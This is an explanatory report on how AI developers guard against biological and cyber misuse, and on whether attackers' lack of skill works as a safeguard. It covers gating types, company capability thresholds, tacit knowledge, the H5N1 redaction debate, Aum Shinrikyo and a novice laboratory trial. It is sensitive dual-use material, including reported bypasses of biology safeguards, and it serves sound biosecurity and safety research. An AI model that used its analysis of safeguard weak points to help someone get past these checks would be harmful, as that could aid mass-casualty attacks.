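# Misuse Safeguards That Rely on Attackers Lacking Skill

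## Why attackers' lack of expertise has counted as a safeguard

Misuse safeguards are measures that keep people from using an AI system to do harm. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have focused much of this work on preventing biological and computer attacks, where one success could hurt a great many people. Many of these safeguards rest on the assumption that people who want to cause such harm do not know how, and will fail if the model withholds expert help.

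Suppose a user asks a chatbot why an attempt to grow a virus in cultured cells failed. A biology student, a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to grow a pathogen to release it could all ask this in the same words, and a good answer would help all of them.

Developers already test their models on questions of this type. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the language model Beam's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting that excludes openly hazardous material. Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* had listed help with failed laboratory procedures among the hypothetical ways a model could assist an attacker. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the milder example of a question about which features of a virus's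 surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul places such requests in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. A safeguard that examines only the text cannot reliably determine either.

### Dual use, misuse and uplift

Knowledge is dual-use if people can apply it to both beneficial and harmful ends. The term used to distinguish civilian from military applications. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a paper on language technology research, describes a wider contrast between legitimate and illegitimate purposes, since civilians can now misuse widely available tools outside war. In biology, legitimate and illegitimate work often involves the same steps. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.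 Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 applies the term "misuse" to cases where someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or commit crimes, and treats malfunctions as a separate category of risk.

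Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available resources. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to a reader who owns the textbook. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet as the baseline because it is the easiest alternative to reach. Online material is cluttered and contradictory, and a website cannot help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might be able to separate reliable information from misleading information and answer follow-up questions.

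The size of the uplift depends on who receives it. A novice has little expertise in the field concerned, while an expert has professional skill. The student is a benign novice. A malicious novice intends harm, as does a malicious expert or the programme the expert works for. Companies differ in the least-skilled group they consider. Anthropic was concerned in 2025 about people with "basic STEM backgrounds", who know more science than the average adult. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* refers to people with "minimal expertise", and also to highly skilled actors whom a model might assist. A finding about one of these groups may not hold for the others.

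A safety classifier is an automated system, usually smaller than the model it protects, that screens requests or answers and triggers a block when it detects material in a restricted category. A false positive is a block on material outside the category, and a false negative is a failure to catch material inside it. Both errors are defined by content, so counting them can miss the effect on people. Anthropic includes dual-use virology in the scope of the classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model. If the vaccine researcher's question triggers a block, that block is not a false positive, even though the researcher is harmless and goes without the answer. Two other measures count users instead. A gate is any safeguard that lets some people through and stops others. Its pass rate is the share of benign users it lets through, and its leak rate is the share of malicious users it lets through.

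### The argument for relying on skill

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. As long as only a small number of highly trained people have the ability, the risk from lone individuals and small groups stays fairly low. Amodei draws on a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy published some 25 years earlier.

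Amodei adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague is probably highly educated, with a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill strangers for no gain. The disturbed loner who does want to lacks the discipline or skill. The effect is a form of protection that nobody designed, and a safeguard can take advantage of it if four premises hold:

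1. Serious harm needs skill that public information does not supply.
2. Most people who want to cause such harm lack that skill.
3. Neither AI nor any other cheap source can supply it.
4. Withholding what attackers lack does not withhold what legitimate users need.

The first three premises explain why most would-be attackers fail. The last concerns the price that everyone else pays for the protection.

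When no model could supply expertise, premise 3 held without any effort from developers. Once a model can supply that expertise, its developer has to withhold it, and can do so only for its own product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, warns that safeguards on proprietary models may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without such safeguards.

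**Skill beyond public information (premise 1).** In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, compared the physical work of a biology laboratory to a trade that people learn almost by apprenticeship. Someone who has the recipe may still be unable to bake the soufflé. Such know-how is usually called tacit knowledge. According to Anthropic, it includes the visual cues that accompany the timing of a reaction, and parts of a procedure that nobody wrote down. Endy sees it as one of several obstacles, along with an inherited cultural prohibition on biological weapons and the "moat" that faces beginners.

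Published information may still matter more than this suggests. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argued that biological information, rather than materials, was increasingly the main security concern, and that existing security approaches were poorly suited to managing it. The strongest evidence against premise 1 would be cases where, without expert help, untrained people complete difficult laboratory work using only public sources, or computer attackers do serious damage with tools they barely understand.

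Amodei accepts that skilled people with murderous motives exist, but considers them rare. They could be rare and still account for most of the danger. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, each of which an actor may fail. It assumes that the chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and that there are very many weak actors and few strong ones. In the model, the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. If an attack requires fewer steps, weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source.

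Case histories are the most direct evidence on whether attackers lack expertise. If most people who carried out or seriously attempted such attacks were trained professionals or had a state programme behind them, then a safeguard against novices is aimed at the wrong group. But the historical record can also understate the threat from novices, because it covers a period when unskilled people had little chance of getting far enough to appear in it.

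Premise 3 is that attackers have no easy substitute for skill. Companies have already acted on doubts about this premise. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that in 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. That result is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models do provide such help. To refute the premise, researchers would need controlled comparisons in which novices with a model succeed at realistic tasks where similar novices without one fail. A model's score on an expert examination is only indirect evidence, since a beginner may not know what to ask or how to carry out the answer.

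Even if expertise becomes easy to obtain, a shortage of motivated attackers might still protect the public. Amodei discusses the possibility that many violent people lack the patience for a months-long project, even with an AI system to guide them, or find biological weapons unappealing. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change and ideologically driven terrorists have often invested a great deal of time and effort. His argument is a persuasive reason for precaution, but it does not establish how many people would try.

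**No loss to legitimate users (premise 4).** OpenAI describes its task in biology as enabling scientific progress "while maintaining the barrier to harmful information". It can do both only to the extent that harmful information can be separated from the information scientists need. In 2025 Anthropic said that its classifiers blocked a "narrow class" of potentially harmful information, which would keep the loss to other users small. Records of legitimate users losing help they need would be evidence against the premise, as would technical findings that harmless and harmful projects run into the same problems. Students already pose a difficulty, since they may lack exactly the same knowledge as a malicious novice.

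### Four kinds of gate

Developers have several ways to decide who receives help with the failed virus culture, and the four premises matter mainly to one of them.

A skill gate is a safeguard that works only because the people it is meant to stop lack some ability. It may leave out details a beginner needs, or rely on the task requiring tacit knowledge or a long series of difficult steps. For example, if a chatbot explains in general terms why lab cultures fail but omits the specifics, a vaccine researcher or a malicious expert can probably work out the rest, while a student or a malicious novice remains stuck.

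An intent gate decides whether to allow a request by inferring the user's purpose from the request, the conversation or a pattern of use. For example, it allows a question about coursework but blocks one that mentions hurting people. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) suggest a two-stage version in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, in which software first detects every request for a dual-use ability and a separate classifier then tries to distinguish legitimate from malicious intent. Wybitul objects to inferring intent because the evidence comes from the user, who can make it up.

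An identity gate grants or refuses access based on the user's verified identity, including employer, credentials and location. Under Wybitul's proposal, a user would need a biosafety certification to get an answer about viral surface proteins. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a similar scheme for computer security. The model would block most users' requests for proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker could use a software flaw), but would still allow such requests from authorised security researchers.

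A capability gate withholds one of a model's abilities from all general users, whatever their purpose. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, or leave the ability in place and block access to it. Anthropic blocked access when it launched Fable 5, using a classifier that detected almost all biology queries and sent them to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Classifiers can serve as intent gates or capability gates, depending on whether they respond to signs of the user's purpose or only to the subject of the request.

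The Frontier Model Forum sorts the same measures by technique. Its categories include limits on what a model knows, training that teaches a model to refuse, monitoring of requests and answers, and control of access. Reliance on attackers' lack of skill has no category of its own, which is understandable because it is usually an assumption behind some other measure. For example, a developer who filters detailed laboratory protocols out of the training data has built a capability gate, but it prevents an attack only if the attacker needs those protocols.

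Developers also combine gates. Reuel and colleagues called authorisation schemes for dual-use abilities hypothetical. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later announced a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards, is for members of trusted access programmes. These programmes give vetted users abilities that are blocked for everyone else. The public version has a capability gate, and an identity gate controls access to Mythos 5.1.

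### Two meanings of "capability-based gating"

"Capability-based gating" can refer to the user's ability or the model's, and the two kinds of safeguard have nearly opposite effects. A skill gate in effect tests users' ability without telling them, and the vaccine researcher and the malicious expert pass while both novices fail. A capability gate restricts the model's ability instead, so all four are denied the same help.

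Skill gates and capability gates fail for different reasons. Users can get past a skill gate by becoming more skilled, with help from a colleague, a course or another company's model, even if the gate never changes. A capability gate fails when users recover the blocked ability or find it in another system. Even if it holds perfectly, it may do little against a malicious expert who never needed the model's help.

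OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company judges that safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risks of severe harm. The threshold determines when safeguards become necessary, but the company still has to choose among safeguards that depend on a user's skill, intent or identity, or on the model's capability.

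## Three ways a safeguard can depend on skill

A safeguard that relies on attackers lacking skill can work because they lack information, because the task has many difficult steps, or because it requires know-how that people acquire only by practice. Attackers overcome these obstacles in different ways, so a new tool may remove one and leave the others.

### Knowledge friction

Knowledge friction is a skill gate that leaves out or keeps vague the information that a beginner needs but an expert can fill in. An example is the chatbot that gives only a general account of why virus cultures fail.

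Omitting a detail stops only people who have the skill to use it but couldn't work it out alone, which normally takes more skill. Anyone less skilled would fail even with the detail, while those who can work it out don't need to be given it. The people stopped include benign novices as well as malicious ones.

In principle, knowledge friction fails whenever an attacker can get the missing detail elsewhere, whether from another publication, a knowledgeable friend or a second model that answers in full. Patient coaching can also increase the number of people the omission has to stop, by lowering the skill needed to use a detailed protocol. A model that coaches well but withholds details could therefore make those details more useful to an attacker who finds them elsewhere.

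In June 2025 OpenAI made knowledge friction its default for how its models answer the general public on dual-use biology. It said it trained its models to provide "high-level insights that support expert understanding" while withholding enough detail to prevent misuse by novices.

The best-known attempt to apply knowledge friction to biology came a decade before chatbots. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but has killed roughly half of those with confirmed infections. Both groups had produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans. The US government, which had funded the work,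 asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would allow someone to repeat the experiments. The government was to arrange for people with a legitimate need to receive the full versions. The plan therefore relied on knowledge friction for the published papers and an identity gate for the full versions.

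The board explained its reasons in a statement early in 2012. It considered the possible harm unusually large because a pandemic with such a virus could be catastrophic, and it thought full publication would help some person, organisation or government develop a similar virus for harmful purposes. Without full publication, health authorities could still learn that H5N1 might become able to spread between mammals, and prepare for it.

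Kawaoka replied in *Nature* that redaction would not prevent misuse, because enough information was already public for someone to attempt such work, and would make the findings harder for legitimate scientists to obtain. Supporters of full publication also wanted surveillance laboratories to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. In February, experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva preferred full publication after a delay. They doubted that anyone could quickly set up a system for restricted sharing, since nobody had decided who would hold the details or who would qualify to receive them.

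At the end of March the board examined revised versions of both papers and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse. They had also seen new evidence that knowing specific mutations could improve surveillance, and gave weight to international cooperation on flu, which depends on countries sharing information freely. The papers appeared in May and June 2012.

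Much of this disagreement was about who falls between the two levels of skill. In 2012 few people could have carried out the experiments even with complete instructions, and many of them were professionals who could have reconstructed much of what the journals left out. Redaction would mainly have hindered trained groups with good laboratories but no experience of this particular problem. The board's members could reasonably disagree about how many such groups existed and how long the omission would delay them. The board's reversal is weak evidence against knowledge friction in general, because the papers had changed and no system for restricted sharing was in place. But it does suggest that withholding details is hard to sustain when many legitimate users need them and nobody has a workable way to identify those users.

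### The complexity barrier

A complexity barrier is a skill gate that relies on a task having too many difficult steps for an unskilled person to combine. It can work even if every step is in a textbook and a beginner could manage any one of them with enough time. Similarly, a patient amateur can learn to lay bricks, wire a socket and fit a pipe, yet may be unable to build a house, because the jobs have to be done in the right order and a mistake in one may not be noticed until the next has covered it.

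The length of a task matters because differences in skill at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 20 independent steps and allows one attempt at each. A beginner with an 80 per cent chance of completing each step has about a 1 per cent chance of completing the project (0.8 to the power of 20). Someone with a 95 per cent chance at each step has about a 36 per cent chance, roughly thirty times the beginner's.

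The protection shrinks quickly if the beginner can try again. With three attempts at each step and a reliable sign of failure, the beginner's chance per step rises from 80 per cent to 99.2 per cent, and the chance of completing the project rises to about 85 per cent. Patience and good feedback can therefore make up for a lot of missing skill. Real projects are harder, since failures often give no clear sign, errors carry over into later steps, and materials and money run out. But the calculation shows why advice on what went wrong may help a beginner more than another set of instructions.

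Automation also weakens the barrier by shortening the chain. If a machine completes 15 of the 20 steps without error, the beginner with one attempt at each of the remaining five has about a 33 per cent chance of completing all five. In Sandberg and Nelson's model of biological attacks, a shorter chain also favours weaker actors.

A complexity barrier stops people who cannot organise and check a long piece of work. That includes most novices and some experts, since a specialist in one stage may know little about the others. A well-run team can get past the barrier by dividing the work. In principle, one person can also get past it with an AI system that plans the project, checks each result or carries out the steps itself.

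### The tacit-knowledge bottleneck

A tacit-knowledge bottleneck is a skill gate that relies on know-how learned by practice and hard to convey in writing. Anyone who has not practised the particular task lacks that know-how, whatever their purpose. This includes a biology student, and may include a professor who has not worked at a laboratory bench for 20 years.

An experienced colleague or a long period of trial and error can remove this bottleneck, but publishing more text does little to help. An AI system could remove it by watching the work and correcting mistakes as they happened, or machines could take over the handwork. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes autonomous laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation. A person who could send work to such a laboratory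 would need less manual skill, although the laboratory's operator could still refuse the job. Experiments can test whether the need for tacit knowledge still stops novices.

Companies already act as though a model's written advice can give beginners some of this know-how. OpenAI said in 2025 that guidance on troubleshooting in a wet laboratory, where people handle living material and chemicals, could be risky in the wrong hands. It was also investing in studies of how well novices perform harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help.

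One project can involve all of these obstacles. A novice trying to grow a virus in cultured cells may not know a particular setting, may lose track of a weeks-long procedure, and may fail to recognise that the cells are unhealthy. A sentence of text would supply the setting and a good project plan would help with the procedure, but recognising unhealthy cells probably takes practice or a teacher. A developer that relies on attackers' lack of skill therefore has to know which obstacle is stopping them, because a safeguard that withholds settings adds little if what attackers lack is practice.

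### Novices and experts in company policy

AI companies have written assumptions about skill into the policies that determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. These policies define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The definitions usually specify whom the model would be helping.

OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry distinguish between novices and experts. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to a "novice" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the higher, Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches that threshold if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention, in which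 case the user's skill hardly matters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar division. Its lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make and use existing kinds of weapons. Its higher threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Such a team is already skilled, but the model would supply the rare expertise it lacks.

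Anthropic has changed the group that its upper threshold describes. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for new weapons again to better match the danger it had in mind. Its description of the less skilled group has stayed almost the same since its 2024 policy. Anthropic explained in that policy that helping such people could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

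Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, classifies attackers by resources instead of skill. Both of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concern help to "low to medium resourced actors". The tracked level concerns attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm, and the critical level concerns help that adds to the expected harm on a severe scale. A malicious lone virologist has few resources but a great deal of skill, while a rich group with no scientists has ample resources but little skill. Google's wording could cover the virologist, whom a threshold for novices would leave out.

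The policies also differ in what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Google's requirements include a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. At its lower threshold, Anthropic requires its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it first put into effect in May 2025.

| Threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Who receives the help | What the company does |
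|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Novices with a basic relevant background, making known threats | Puts misuse safeguards in place before outside release and tightens security |
| OpenAI: Critical | Experts developing new threats, or nobody if the model can do all the work | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic: weapons that are not new | People with basic technical backgrounds | Maintains or improves ASL-3 protections |
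| Anthropic: new weapons | Well-resourced teams without a leading specialist | Extends protections at least as strong to more uses, and advises policymakers on detection and response |
| Google: tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources, causing significant harm | Applies safeguards and reviews the remaining risk before outside release |
| Google: critical level | Actors with low to medium resources, adding to harm on a severe scale | Does the same, with a safety case, and recommends stronger security for the model |

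OpenAI's Critical threshold carries the most drastic consequence, at least as written. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole have a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, but its own plan for its higher threshold is milder. It says it cannot commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone, because a developer that stopped while others continued might leave the world less safe. Helen King, Google's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July that the company's models had not reached the critical level and that it would not launch a model that was reaching it without appropriate safeguards (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

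In the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, the lower thresholds cover people with basic training who want help with known weapons, and the higher ones cover skilled people who want help with new weapons. An expert who wants help with a known weapon does not clearly fit either description. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, nearly makes this gap explicit. Its lowest risk tier includes models that lower barriers for experts, as well as models whose general information "requires expert interpretation to be actionable".

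This choice is sensible if experts gain little from a model. An expert may already be able to make a known weapon, whereas a model's help could turn many novices into attackers. But greater speed or reliability could matter a great deal to a small programme that has the knowledge and is short of staff. If malicious experts account for much of the danger, as Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests they might, then thresholds that largely overlook them for known weapons miss much of the danger.

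OpenAI's documents show how hard it is to decide what counts as expert help. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists step-by-step guidance with specific settings and troubleshooting of common failures as examples of its lowest tier. In 2025 the company had said that detailed step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting could be risky. The difference may come from the documents' purposes, since the tiers measure what a model adds to public information and the earlier policy concerns what the public should receive. Even so, a type of answer that looks harmless when the imagined reader is an expert can look dangerous when the reader is a novice.

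A company also has to choose what to compare the model's help with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for its higher threshold, and Google uses a world without generative AI. These fixed comparisons stop a model from seeming harmless merely because its competitors are equally dangerous. They also differ from the ordinary sense of uplift, which compares a model with whatever else a person could use today. Google considers current alternatives at a later stage, when it checks whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

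Thresholds for computer attacks depend much less on who the user is. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. Such a model would remove the complexity barrier for anyone able to use it freely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

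The month before, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the abilities of future models. By then it had paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that type was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to early evidence about Astra and partly to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

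Companies in the United States have considerable freedom to choose these definitions. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that Congress had passed no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI, either in general or in biology.

### Protections designed around non-experts

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) shows how an assumption about skill can influence both the decision to introduce a safeguard and its design. The safeguards applied to models that could significantly help people with basic science or engineering backgrounds to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for which Anthropic could not rule this out.

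Anthropic expected the most serious attempts to take weeks or months, and expected non-experts to need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of questions. This forecast describes the complexity barrier, since the project would be too long for a non-expert to complete without repeated help. The company therefore concentrated on stopping attackers from getting reliable answers to most of their questions in a field. It was less concerned about an occasional harmful answer, which on this view would not help a novice much.

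The protections included classifiers that screened conversations in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and exemptions for users Anthropic had vetted by hand. The report also uses the time specialist testers need to defeat a safeguard as a measure of its protection.

Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might quickly get a good plan from the model and then spend months carrying it out without the model. It thought this less likely than sustained use of the model, but said it could not be confident. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, and acknowledged that its protection was weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

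That exception matters most for malicious experts. A novice may need help with dozens of steps, while a trained professional may need help with only one. Because skilled attackers tend to need fewer answers, a defence that works by interrupting a long series of questions has fewer chances to stop them. The report therefore offers less assurance about attackers with professional training than about the group it was meant to cover.

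The same focus on ordinary users affected how Anthropic protected the model itself from theft. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one did not change the risk significantly. Google makes a related argument in its framework, that the attackers who would gain most from its models' help with such weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft. Both arguments are reasonable if the threat comes from many people with little skill, but less convincing if it comes from a few capable people, since one stolen copy could be enough for them.

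The ASL-3 protections remain the minimum in Anthropic's current policy, although the company has changed the safeguards within them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biology safeguards and its blocks on access from certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described these users as "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. The cases show that trained professionals, whom the 2025 analysis did not focus on, were among those getting past the safeguards, but they are not evidence that malicious experts did so.

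## Whether hands-on knowledge still stops novices in biology

Anthropic's forecast that a non-expert would need dozens of answers does not establish whether any number of answers would be enough. If laboratory work depends on know-how that people gain only by practice, this tacit-knowledge bottleneck stops novices even when a model answers every question, and developers can more safely let models tell biology students more. If novices can do the work from written advice, protection has to depend much more on models withholding information.

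### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and ride bicycles but cannot state the rules they follow, and written instructions on how to balance would not keep a beginner upright.

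In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to study the role of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons development. They concluded that it was crucial, and that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". Even if the documents survived, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to rediscover part of how to make them.

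In an article for The Independent, the two researchers wrote that the physicists of the Manhattan Project had underestimated this part of the work. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because the design work there would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

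Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated explicitly. The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters a great deal for AI. Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down. For example, a technician may distrust a certain supplier's materials and could explain why if asked. A model trained on enough manuals, forum posts and scientists' notes may be able to pass on this kind of advice. Other know-how, such as a steady hand, can't be put into words at all, so a novice has to practise or find a machine that does the job.

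In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguish several kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually has not. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. "Communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members each hold only part of it.

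Communal knowledge is central to the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she argues that knowledge is a greater obstacle to biological weapons than scarce materials, and that policy experts focus on materials because they think about biological weapons as they do nuclear ones. Lewis and colleagues also considered information more important than materials in biology, but they were worried about what scientists publish. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that much of the knowledge that matters is never published.

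Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from state programmes. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* discusses cases where even governments with ample resources failed. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet weapon designed by an institute in Russia and produced by a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory had samples and extensive written instructions, yet production took five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment, expertise and surroundings took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

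Written instructions were not enough even for the factory's staff, who were professionals with government support. But the Soviet designers were trying to transfer large-scale production of a weapon, which is much harder than growing a small amount of something in a laboratory. The case is therefore better evidence about the last stages of a weapons programme than about the first.

### Aum Shinrikyo

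Outside government programmes, the most important case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It is best known for releasing a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it had already spent years trying to make biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied that effort with the help of key insiders (*Aum Shinrikyo*, 2012).

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult released its biological material several times, and apparently nobody fell ill, including members who had accidentally exposed themselves.

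Bleek attributes part of the failure to missing hands-on knowledge, since the head of the programme had studied viruses and lacked experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research, made the same point at the launch of the first edition. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained person making a chemical weapon follows the recipe. If they are right, a lack of hands-on knowledge helped stop a man with more training than the novices in any AI company's policy. Expertise in biology is narrow, so a malicious expert in one specialty may be close to a novice in another.

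The cult was also inept. It began mass production without evidence that it had a dangerous organism, and Bleek thinks it probably never did. Its leader's whims set the direction of the work, and members once dismantled their facilities because they feared a police raid. Bleek lists many other obstacles, and any one of several would have been enough to stop an attack, so it is hard to say how much the lack of practice contributed. Some of the worst mistakes were failures of planning and checking that a competent adviser could have pointed out. Bleek also warns that later groups may be less clumsy.

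Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread weapons of this type, Aum's and the 2001 letters to the US media and Congress. Two cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion about novices, and both happened before anyone could ask a chatbot for help.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

An experiment can separate the effect of lack of practice from the effects of bad management and secrecy, at least for harmless laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

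The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere. They were closer to the people with basic technical backgrounds described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds than to the general public.

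All participants first took a four-hour course in using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks, videos and forums, but the researchers blocked all chatbots. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on, so the trial measured what the models could teach novices, not what a member of the public could get past the safeguards.

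The study held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could repeat a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

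The team registered its main outcome before the trial began, so it could not later choose whichever measure looked best. The outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The risk ratio, the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

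The interval covers the effects reasonably compatible with the data, from AI access cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. It is wide because only nine people succeeded. With four more successes in the AI group, the success rate with AI would have been 1.58 times the rate without it, and the models would have appeared helpful.

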